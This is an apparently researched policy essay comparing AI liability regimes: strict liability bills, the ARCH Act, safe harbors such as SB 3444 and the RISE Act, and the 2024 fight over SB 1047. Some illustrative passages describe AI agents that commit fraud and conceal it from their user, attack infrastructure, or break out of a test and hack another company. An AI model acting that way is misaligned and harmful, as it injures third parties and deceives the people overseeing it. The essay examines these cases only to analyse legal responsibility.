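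It is still unclear how much care existing law requires of AI developers. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, have argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. But legal experts told Eastland that few precedents show how careful a developer must be or how to divide responsibility between the developer and the user. LawAI had warned senators that existing law would do too little to deter malicious misuse and that courts, which decide one case at a time, might be slow to respond. A statute would have given courts a starting point, though it would have left some questions open.

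### The case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. If the driver of a large SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have been safer. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) similarly expects courts in AI cases to ask whether the company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether anyone should have built such a system, given how little researchers know about controlling it.

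This casts doubt on the delay example above, which assumed that a court would weigh every cost and benefit. If Weil is right, a developer that ran the usual two weeks of tests might escape liability even though, under the formula, it should have tested for two months.

Under strict liability, a court doesn't need to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. The developer pays for the harm, so it has a reason to look for any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including ones that no regulator has thought of. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which already carry strict liability. Weil also argues that legislators can adopt the rule without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, because a company that considers its model harmless should expect to pay little.

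### Rhode Island's bills

Rhode Island legislators turned part of this argument into a bill in 2025, numbered S 358 in the Senate and H 5224 in the House. Weil helped design it. The House text, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), copies SB 1047's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. It has no minimum harm. The developer is strictly liable for an injury if all of these conditions hold:

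- The injured person was not a user of the model.
- The model caused the injury by doing something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human did it.
- Neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended this conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

Weil gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides to steal people's identities through fake emails and hides this from the user. The victims can't recover damages from the user, who did nothing wrong. To recover from the developer under existing law, they would have to prove which precaution it omitted. Under the bill, the developer would pay. Because many torts depend on a person's state of mind, a court would presume that the agent had the intention a human in its place would have had.

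The rule is less strict than its name suggests, because a developer avoids liability if it shows that the model met the standard of care for humans who do the same job. The bill therefore applies a test of reasonable conduct to the model's behavior, whereas ordinary negligence law applies it to the people who built the model. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, favors the focus on those people. The human standard makes sense for an AI bookkeeper or driver, but it gives little guidance about an agent that attacks ten thousand networks in a night, because no human does comparable work.

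The bill has no special rule for open weights, but its conditions would help their developers in cases of deliberate misuse. A developer would not be strictly liable if a terrorist used its published model to make a pathogen, because the user intended the harm. The same applies if somebody removed the safeguards and should have expected the result. But the developer would be liable if an agent running on its published weights committed a crime that nobody anticipated, however long ago it published the model.

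Rhode Island's drafters also changed SB 1047's awkward clause about cheap fine-tunes. Their text counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning cost no more than $1 million. This covers the hobbyist's $50,000 version from the earlier example but not the company's $20 million version, which cost too much to be a derivative and used too few operations to be a new covered model.

A new version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), dropped the compute and cost thresholds. It would apply to anyone who trains or fine-tunes an AI system, so a hobbyist who did either would face strict liability as a developer. It would protect users as well as bystanders. But meeting the human standard of care would defeat every claim against the developer, including ordinary negligence claims. FastDemocracy's *HB 8052* (2026) lists no action after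 the House referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on February 27.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published model bills for state legislators in July 2026. Its main reason for strict liability is that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a few companies' labs (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

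The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) would make frontier developers strictly liable for four kinds of harm: at least 100 deaths, at least 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage apply to totals over twelve months, so the thousand ransomware attacks from the earlier example would count.

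The act covers only developers that have done a training run above 10^26 operations and control a model capable of causing such harm. The compute figure is in brackets, so a state could choose a different one. The nonprofit from the earlier examples would be covered if its model was dangerous enough, but a Chinese lab with a model like Kimi K3 would not be, however dangerous its model was.

The ARCH Act explicitly makes a developer that publishes a model's weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model, or of any model derived from it, for five years after release. It is not clear whether this clause limits the developer's liability or adds to it. The act's general rule has no time limit and doesn't require the harm to be foreseeable. If the clause replaces that rule, an open-weight developer would stop being liable after five years while a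 closed developer would remain liable, even though the closed developer could still switch its model off.

The act also extends liability to distillation. If a rival trains a model on a frontier model's outputs, the frontier model's developer can be liable for catastrophic harm that the rival's model causes, though a court could excuse the developer if its contribution was too remote. The rival, even if it copied the model deliberately, is liable under the act only if it has passed the compute threshold itself.

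The three approaches lead to different results for the same events. The table assumes that the model exceeds every threshold and that victims can prove it caused the harm.

| Event | SB 1047 | Rhode Island, 2025 | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user deliberately kills 200 people with a pathogen | liable if careless | no strict liability | strictly liable |
| An agent unexpectedly attacks a power grid, causing $1.2 billion in damage | liable if careless | strictly liable | strictly liable |
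| An agent unexpectedly steals $50,000 from a stranger | ordinary negligence law | strictly liable | ordinary negligence law |

A second model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would apply product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defective product. It treats a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. The victim would still have to show a defect, so this bill is closer to negligence than the ARCH Act is. A court would consider the developer's testing, security and safeguards, and whether people could realistically have stopped the model. Following the state of the art would not by itself protect a developer.

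For an open-weight model, the court would ask whether the developer had tested how easily fine-tuning removes the safeguards. The original developer is not liable if somebody else substantially altered the model, unless the developer should have known that the release would enable the alteration. Because it is well known that people remove safeguards from open models, this exception would rarely help. The bill also counts anyone who meets either of its two tests as a developer, so it would cover the Chinese lab if its model were capable enough.

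### Liability proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several versions of these rules. One is the AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin in September 2025, which would classify AI systems as products (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). The act's definition of AI systems includes any software that uses algorithms to help make decisions, so it covers far more than frontier models (Barnes & Thornburg, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025).

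Other drafts use a duty of care. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would combine a duty of care with a federal power to block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

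By October, legislators were concentrating on AI agents. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm that their agents cause (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Like Rhode Island's bill, the draft addresses the gap that arises when an agent injures a stranger. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing legislation that includes company liability (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards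 and Liability*, 2026).

### Objections to strict liability

Strict liability can stop releases that are good for society, such as release A, whose developer collects too little of the benefit to cover the expected harm. Weil considers fears about innovation overstated, because AI is so valuable that developers will still have strong reasons to invest after paying for the harm. This is a good argument for a company that sells access to its model and collects much of the value, but a poor one for a nonprofit that gives its weights away, because the benefit to users would not help the nonprofit pay a judgment.

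Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, objects that state liability rules would differ and that judges lack technical expertise. Weil replies that a strict liability rule has no compliance requirements that could vary between states, since a developer pays for the harm it causes. This reply works for a pure strict liability rule but less well for the actual bills, which have different thresholds, harm figures and defenses. And a judge in Rhode Island would still have to decide what a careful human would have done in the model's place.

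The rule also does little to deter a company that couldn't pay for a disaster. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents. Suppose a model causes $10 million of damage in an accident that had a one in a thousand chance of becoming a $1 trillion catastrophe. A court could add $1 billion in punitive damages, the expected harm from that catastrophe, which a large company could pay. But as *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* concedes, existing law allows punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and no court has based them on harm that did not occur. A judge would also need to estimate the probability of the catastrophe.

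Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but make it easier to prove. If a model did something closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, a jury could find the developer careless without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. The victims of the identity-stealing agent would get their case to a jury, but the developer could still try to show that it had been careful. This answers much of the Future of Life Institute's objection about hidden evidence without making careful developers pay damages. The proposal doesn't help plaintiffs when a model answers a terrorist's questions as instructed, because the model has not malfunctioned.

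Ramakrishnan's most serious concern is that liability in general discourages developers from investigating dangers, because investigations create records that victims can use in court. Strict liability weakens this effect, since victims no longer need to prove carelessness, but the records could still help them prove causation or recklessness. Ramakrishnan therefore wants a government agency or neutral experts to check developers' investigations before any harm occurs. SB 1047 partly did this by requiring tests, records and audits. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill instead lets a court draw an adverse inference when a developer can't produce its test results.

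## Safe harbors that protect developers who follow procedures

In a negligence case, a court decides after a disaster whether the developer was careful enough. With a safe harbor, a legislature lists the required steps in advance, and a developer that takes them gets some protection even if a court would have wanted more. American legislators have proposed several since 2024. They are listed here from the weakest protection to the strongest, except that SB 813 appears twice because legislators weakened it:

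| Proposal | What the developer does | What it gets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early versions | Shows that its model lacks dangerous abilities | Exemption from most of the bill's duties | Legislators dropped it in 2024 |
| SB 813, May 2025 | Gets a private body to certify its model | Presumption of reasonable care | Gone before the bill became law |
| SB 813, March 2025 | Gets a private body to certify its model | Defense against most injury claims | Replaced by the presumption |
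| RISE Act, 2025 | Publishes documents about its model | Immunity for errors in professional services | In a US Senate committee |
| SB 3444, 2026 | Publishes a safety protocol and a report | Immunity for critical harms | In an Illinois Senate committee |

### An exemption for models shown to be harmless

The March 2024 version of SB 1047 exempted a model if its developer could reasonably rule out that it had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability, allowing a margin for safety. The bill called this finding a "positive safety determination". An exempt developer did not have to implement the bill's safeguards but could still face ordinary negligence suits.

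Developers could qualify for the exemption before training by arguing that the planned model would be weaker than one that was already exempt. This option would have helped companies behind the frontier. Developers who could not make that case could still train the model under the bill's security and shutdown rules, test it, and then claim the exemption.

Industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer cannot test a model before training it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the bill only required a developer to determine whether it could make the finding. The committee expected that most developers could not make it before training and would use the safeguards instead. The committee was right about the text, but the Chamber's newsletter, CalChamber (2024), still described the requirements as "confusing and infeasible".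 April amendments renamed the finding a "limited duty exemption" and authorized developers to seek it instead of requiring them to consider it.

Under the March text, a developer that wrongly made the finding in good faith still complied if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. This would not have helped if outside researchers discovered a dangerous ability six months after training, because the deadline would have passed. An open-weight developer that had already published its model could not have stopped other people from operating it, even within the 30 days.

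Legislators removed the exemption in the summer of 2024, most likely because it was unpopular with developers. To claim it, developers would have had to prove a negative under penalty of perjury, including about modifications that other people might make. Safety advocates also had little reason to defend a clause that released developers from their duties.

Removing the exemption made the bill more demanding for harmless models. Suppose a company spends $150 million training a video model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and tests show that the model cannot help anyone cause a critical harm. The exemption would have let the company stop there, but the final text still required a full safety protocol and a yearly audit. The exemption had been the part of SB 1047 closest to Heim and Koessler's advice to use compute only as a first filter.

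### California's SB 813 and private certification

*McNerney introduces bill*, published by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office in March 2025, presented SB 813 as a voluntary exchange in which developers that met independent safety standards would become eligible for legal protection. A private "multistakeholder regulatory organization" would certify AI models and applications, and California's Attorney General would choose these organizations for three-year terms. The bill had no compute threshold, so a small open-weight developer could have applied too.

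Certification gave a defendant an affirmative defense, which defeats a claim even if the plaintiff proves carelessness. The defense covered personal injury and property damage and excluded only intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) pointed out that the defense also protected businesses that used a certified product. In the committee's example, a company buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If a car kills a pedestrian, the family cannot recover damages from the company or the developer.

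The Attorney General would have had little control over the certifiers. The bill required the Attorney General to appoint at least one, prohibited changes to an applicant's plan and let each certifier audit its own independence. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier. Industry groups such as TechNet opposed the bill, as did the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs. TechNet preferred established standards bodies and worried that the new ones would exclude industry expertise.

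After the committee's criticism, McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The change also removed the protection for users of the product. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) records a 10-0 vote for the bill in the Judiciary Committee.

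The new version would have changed few negligence cases, because plaintiffs already have to offer evidence of carelessness. It might have mattered when a plaintiff had no such evidence and asked the jury to infer carelessness from the accident itself, because the presumption would have given the developer a response to that inference. Victims of an AI agent that commits a crime nobody expected may have to rely on that inference. A certificate might also have impressed a jury, whatever its formal legal effect.

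Later versions of the bill dropped the legal protection. By January 2026, the bill would have created a state commission to appoint "independent verification organizations", according to the California Legislature. *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists no defense or presumption for developers. The analysis describes a minimum standard based on existing state law and an advanced standard for systems that substantially exceed it. Failing to meet one of the commission's standards would not by itself make a developer liable.

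Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026 together with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework starting January 1 and does not mention protection from lawsuits. A developer can still show a good assessment to a jury as evidence of care, but the jury may disregard it.

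### The RISE Act's immunity for professional tools

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would protect AI developers when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use their products to serve clients. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced it on June 12, 2025. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) called it the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield with a transparency requirement.

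The developer must publish two documents before release and keep them current. A model card describes the training data, test results, limitations and safeguards. A model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including the system prompt, hidden text that the model receives before a user's question. The developer may remove only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each removal in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of known failures and suitable uses.

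In return, the developer is immune from civil liability for the product's errors unless it acted recklessly or committed willful misconduct. The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) defines an error to include false output "that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". The immunity therefore covers many errors that a careful developer would have prevented.

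Suppose a hospital's AI tool recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, and a doctor follows it. The patient can sue the doctor if the doctor should have noticed the error, but may recover nothing if a reasonable doctor would have trusted the tool, even if the developer was careless. Sen. Cynthia Lummis denied that this was "blanket immunity". Her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) argues that disclosure lets professionals choose their tools well and that professionals remain responsible for their advice. This argument works best for errors a professional can check.

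The act requires developers to update their documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure. A developer that misses the deadline loses its immunity for later harm that the missed update causes. The rule gives developers a reason to disclose the failures they find, but less reason to fix them. A developer could document the dosing error, leave it in place and keep its immunity, unless a court considered that reckless.

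The RISE Act has no compute or revenue threshold, so small developers can qualify for its safe harbor. The safe harbor would rarely matter in a catastrophe, because it applies only when a licensed professional uses the AI to serve a client, which excludes terrorists and agents acting by themselves. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors and no action since the bill was introduced, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) shows it still in the Senate Commerce Committee.

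### Illinois's SB 3444, step by step

SB 3444 offers frontier developers immunity for the largest harms. After a disaster, a court would have to answer four questions:

1. Did a frontier model cause or materially enable a critical harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by committing what would be a crime without meaningful human intervention?
2. Did the developer cause the harm intentionally or recklessly?
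3. Had it published a safety and security protocol, and followed it before release?
4. Did it publish a transparency report when it released the model?

If the answers are yes, no, yes and yes, the developer is not liable. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that should have known about a danger but didn't would keep its immunity. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) that a defendant's state of mind usually doesn't matter legally when an activity is highly dangerous, and considered the bill's bar very low by that standard.

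The protocol must summarize the developer's tests, danger thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, security, monitoring and process for deciding when a model needs further assessment. The bill sets no minimum for any of these, so a developer could satisfy the list with a protocol that provides for two days of testing and no outside assessors. The transparency report must summarize the test results and what the developer did about the risks it found. The developer may remove proprietary information from both documents without the written justification that the RISE Act requires.

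The Illinois General Assembly required a developer to follow its protocol only "prior to the release". The developer of a closed model could promise to monitor its users for attempts to make weapons, then cancel the monitoring a week after release. This would break its protocol, but the developer would lose its immunity only if a court found that it had acted recklessly.

A developer can skip both documents for a model it does not expect to differ materially from one it has already evaluated. This avoids unnecessary paperwork for minor updates, but it relies on the developer's own comparison of the two models.

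A developer that has produced a similar protocol can also meet the bill's conditions in either of two other ways:

- It can agree to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. The bill asks for the agreement but does not separately require proof that the developer kept it.
- It can sign a testing agreement with a federal agency. The agreement must give the agency access to the developer's frontier models, help it evaluate them for dangers such as cyber and biological risks, and let the government release information about evaluations of public models.

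Federal testing is the more demanding option because someone outside the company examines the model. But the developer doesn't have to get a good result, or wait for one, before releasing the model. A bad result could still matter in court, since a developer that released a model after federal testers warned it of a serious danger might be reckless. A developer that uses this option must certify the agreement to the Illinois Attorney General. The bill prohibits false statements in the certification but sets no penalty for them.

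The last section of the bill treats a developer as compliant if it follows another state's "substantially similar" safety framework. A large company that already obeys California's SB 53 could therefore argue that it qualifies for immunity in Illinois without doing anything more, even though California's law gives it no immunity.

### Who would get the immunity

In SB 3444, the compute threshold selects developers for protection instead of duties. The table compares the bill with the final version of SB 1047, using the developers from earlier examples:

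| Developer | Training | Duties under SB 1047 | Immunity under SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large closed lab | 3 × 10^26 operations | Yes | Available |
| Nonprofit that publishes its weights | 1.2 × 10^26 operations | Yes | Available |
| Company that fine-tunes the nonprofit's model for $20 million | 1.4 × 10^25 operations | No | Probably none |
| Open-weight lab with a model like Kimi K3 | About 1.7 × 10^25 operations, $32 million | No | None |

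The nonprofit would benefit most, because it earns little from its model and the bill would not fault it for being unable to monitor or withdraw copies. But a smaller open-weight developer has the same problems and would get no help, however carefully it tests its model. For example, OpenAI tested gpt-oss by attacking it, but the model would not have qualified because it was far below the threshold.

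A small developer whose model contributed to a disaster would face ordinary negligence law, while a larger rival responsible for the same damage could be immune. Supporters could argue that small models are unlikely to cause a critical harm, so their developers don't need immunity. That argument was more plausible before open models trained below the threshold came within months of the best closed models in cyber abilities.

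The company that fine-tunes the nonprofit's model might be worse off than without the bill. If both were careless and the model caused a $3 billion disaster, victims could not sue the immune nonprofit and would pursue the company instead. The company might owe damages for dangers that the nonprofit was better placed to find.

### The dispute over SB 3444

OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) described this as a shift for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. A spokesperson said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

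Anthropic opposed the bill, and Cesar Fernandez, who runs the company's state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an overstatement, since the bill would give no immunity to reckless developers or to those whose models caused smaller harms. But Gabriel Weil told Munis that developers would get near total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for a very weak requirement.

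Another critic, Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, said that 90 percent of people polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The question, as Wisor described it, did not mention the conditions developers would have to meet, and mentioning them might have changed some people's answers.

By mid-May, OpenAI had changed its public position. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". Niedermeyer said OpenAI had supported the bill as a step toward consistent national standards, and that some people had taken its silence on the safe harbor as an endorsement. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces the testimony and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, the Illinois bill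 that requires independent audits and later became law.

The text of SB 3444 makes OpenAI's explanation hard to accept. The bill requires the protocol and transparency report only as conditions for immunity, and without the safe harbor it would impose almost no safety duties. BillTrack50 (2026) lists no action on the bill since the Senate sent it back to committee in May.

### Bessent's opposition to a federal waiver

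The dispute reached Congress in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. On September 15, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the companies wanted a liability exemption, and he urged members of both chambers not to consider one. He said safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*).

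The companies' own requests are less clear. Amodei's plan proposed "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while the industry developed voluntary standards. That sounds more like permission for competitors to coordinate than immunity from victims' lawsuits. OpenAI's earlier support for SB 3444 is better evidence of a request for immunity, but the company had disavowed the bill's immunity provision four months before the hearing.

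A week later, Bessent repeated the objection on CNBC. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, quotes Bessent as saying that the labs "can slow down any time they want to" and should take responsibility for themselves. Bessent imagined a lab warning of a 10 percent chance of an extinction-level event while asking the government to remove its liability. Liability would do little in that case, because nobody would be left to sue. The argument works better for smaller disasters, where a company could pay for the damage. Bessent gave a more useful example when he held OpenAI's management responsible after its agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. SB 3444 would protect developers from liability for an incident like that only if it was large enough to count as a critical harm.

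### What safe harbors can achieve

The main benefit of a safe harbor is certainty. Fear of a wrong verdict can stop release A. If $3 million of testing and documentation removed that fear, the developer would release the model, keep $47 million of its $50 million in earnings and leave society $297 million better off. The academics and other AI experts who supported the original SB 813 added that outside specialists could update their standards faster than a government agency. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the bill's predictability but warned lawmakers to be careful about who certifies developers.

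A safe harbor can also ease Ramakrishnan's concern that liability discourages developers from investigating dangers. A developer that earns protection by testing its model and publishing the results has less reason to worry that its own records will be used against it.

The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that no special protection is necessary. Courts already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards, so a developer that met good standards could cite its compliance in its defense. If the standards were poor, following them should not defeat victims' claims. This is a strong argument against immunity, but it does not give release A's developer the certainty it needs before it publishes the model.

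Safe harbors also reduce developers' incentive to do more than the law requires for protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned of a "check-the-box" approach, in which a developer gets its certificate and then has little reason to look for new dangers. A business using a certified product might avoid investigating it so that nobody could later prove intentional misconduct.

Suppose a developer has completed every step required for immunity and then finds a further $10 million safeguard that would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.3 percent, preventing $70 million of expected harm. Under ordinary negligence law, the developer would buy the safeguard because skipping it would expose it to up to $100 million in expected liability. With immunity, it would save $10 million by skipping the safeguard, unless a court would consider that reckless. With a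 presumption of care, it would still buy the safeguard unless the presumption defeated more than nine out of ten valid claims.

The committee also feared that certifiers would lower their standards to compete for developers' fees. Withdrawing a bad certifier's license after a disaster would not compensate the victims.

### How a safe harbor could track risk

The conditions for immunity matter because of releases like Release B, which has $600 million of expected harm. If each developer can earn immunity with $3 million of paperwork, both releases go ahead and society gains $94 million in total, $6 million less than it would with no liability and no paperwork.

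The result changes if a developer has to pass a test of the model's danger instead of publishing one. Suppose the test also costs $3 million, release A always passes, and release B passes one time in ten. A developer that fails faces full liability and withholds its model. Society's expected gain rises to $274 million. Even if the test wrongly failed release A one time in five, the gain would be about $214 million, still far more than perfect paperwork produces in this example.

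The early SB 1047 exemption came closest to such a test because a developer had to show something about the model itself, but developers judged their own models. SB 813 would have used outside judges, but it did not specify how much risk a certified model could pose. A better safe harbor would have an assessor chosen by the state, not the developer, estimate how much the model adds to existing risks and compare the result with a published limit. Any developer could apply, whatever its revenue or training compute.

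A safe harbor should cover only the dangers that the assessor tested for. If a model passed a biological test, its developer would get no protection in a case about damage to a power grid. While tests remain crude, a presumption that the developer took reasonable care is also safer than immunity, because a victim can still show that the developer ignored an obvious precaution.

The developer of a closed model could lose protection if it learned of a new danger and did not fix it within 30 days, the deadline the RISE Act sets for disclosure. Developers cannot repair weights they have already published, so the assessor of an open-weight model would have to do more before release, including fine-tuning the model to bring out dangerous abilities. The limit on added risk would also need a margin for methods that nobody has invented yet. Some models that would qualify if kept on a company's servers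 would then fail as open-weight releases, which is appropriate if the expected harm is higher.

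## How developers and open-source advocates fought the bills

Serious opposition to SB 1047 began after the California Senate passed it in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. Over the summer, AI companies, investors, academics and open-source groups sent letters to legislators and the governor. They won many of the changes they asked for, but most still wanted a veto.

### The opponents

Much of the early opposition came from trade associations. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet as opponents, along with groups that had no obvious stake in frontier models, such as the Flasher Barricade Association. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told Fortune (2024) that he had not expected such a large counter-offensive.

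Meta, Microsoft and Google also wrote to lawmakers, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). Meta had the most at stake because it published the strongest American open-weight models. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports that Meta executive Rob Sherman complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and of a mandate to meet standards that did not exist. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued publicly that governments should regulate applications of AI, not research and development.

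OpenAI (2024) objected mainly to California acting at all. In a letter of August 21, it argued that federal agencies have the expertise to handle biological and nuclear risks, and that states should work on problems such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. It also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, answered that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was nearly true, since OpenAI's only complaint about the bill's contents was that it made state agencies responsible for biological and nuclear risks. Two years later, OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, a law on the same subject.

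Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, sent a much more detailed letter, which was wrong on some points and right on others. The firm claimed that the training costs of early-stage start-ups routinely exceed $100 million, citing start-ups that had raised more than that from investors. But raising that much doesn't mean spending it on one model. The firm also counted three existing models above the limit of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning, but that limit applied only to fine-tuning a covered model, and the developers of those three had trained them from scratch.

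The firm was right that the fine-tuning test then had no minimum cost. It also noticed that the shutdown rule expressly excluded only derivatives outside the developer's control, so a court might have applied the rule to every copy of the covered model itself. The legislature later fixed both problems. No court heard the firm's constitutional arguments that the bill was too vague and burdened interstate commerce.

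Two computer scientists argued against holding developers liable for other people's misuse of their models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had founded the AI start-up World Labs, wrote in a Fortune op-ed (2024) that no developer can predict every use of its model. Andrew Ng, in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, objected that a model's builder might be liable for harm someone else did with it. Li also warned that a mandatory "kill switch" would cripple open-source development. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that, as he understood the latest version of the bill, the requirement no longer applied to models outside the developer's control.

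The open-source groups were more conciliatory. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that they supported the bill's goals and its plan for a public computing cluster, but they asked for a clearer definition of "reasonable assurance". They also objected to making developers identify tests that would establish the safety of other people's versions, and compared this to making a word processor's developer guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They wanted the regulator to update the thresholds in consultation with the open-source community, which the June text already required.

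### The supporters and Anthropic's two letters

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on neural networks, supported the bill, as did Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. The four signed a joint letter in August calling the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation. In Fortune (2024), Bengio described it as "a positive and reasonable step" that would also encourage safety research. Encode Justice, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill.

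Anthropic took a position between the two camps. In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill unless legislators changed it substantially. The company's main complaint was that the state could sue over an inadequate safety protocol before any harm had occurred, although nobody yet knew what an adequate one looked like. It had spent months drafting its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities the first time it applied the policy to a product. It proposed three rules instead:

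1. A developer whose model costs more than $100 million to train must publish a safety protocol, but the state does not prescribe its contents.
2. Before any harm occurs, the state mostly enforces honesty about the protocol.
3. If a catastrophe happens and a poor protocol materially contributed to it, the developer shares liability, even if someone else also caused it.

The letter called the third rule the core of the proposal. It argued that a laptop manufacturer is not responsible if a terrorist plans an attack on one of its laptops, because it has no realistic way to prevent the misuse. An AI developer can train its model to refuse, so the letter argued that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

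On August 21, after the amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and the version it wanted, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this. It still worried that the Attorney General could seek an injunction before any harm occurred, and that the state's binding rules for auditors could become another form of early enforcement. It also thought the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents was too short and had asked for 15 days.

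The laws that states later enacted resemble the first two of Anthropic's rules but leave out the third. SB 53 adopted the 15-day deadline. The August letter had warned that, under this combination, developers who only have to publish their practices could declare very weak ones and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 adds fines for a large developer that breaks its own framework, but the developer still decides how demanding most of the framework is.

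### Which objections changed the bill

Most of the specific complaints led to an amendment. The table combines the June changes with those in Calvin's August list:

| Objection | Change | Month in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The "similar performance" clause would cover small developers | Clause removed and $100 million cost test added | June |
| Open-weight developers can't shut down strangers' copies | Duty limited to what the developer controls | June, then August |
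| Developers can't specify every test before training | Specific tests due before release | August |
| Company officers could face perjury charges | Penalty of perjury removed | August |
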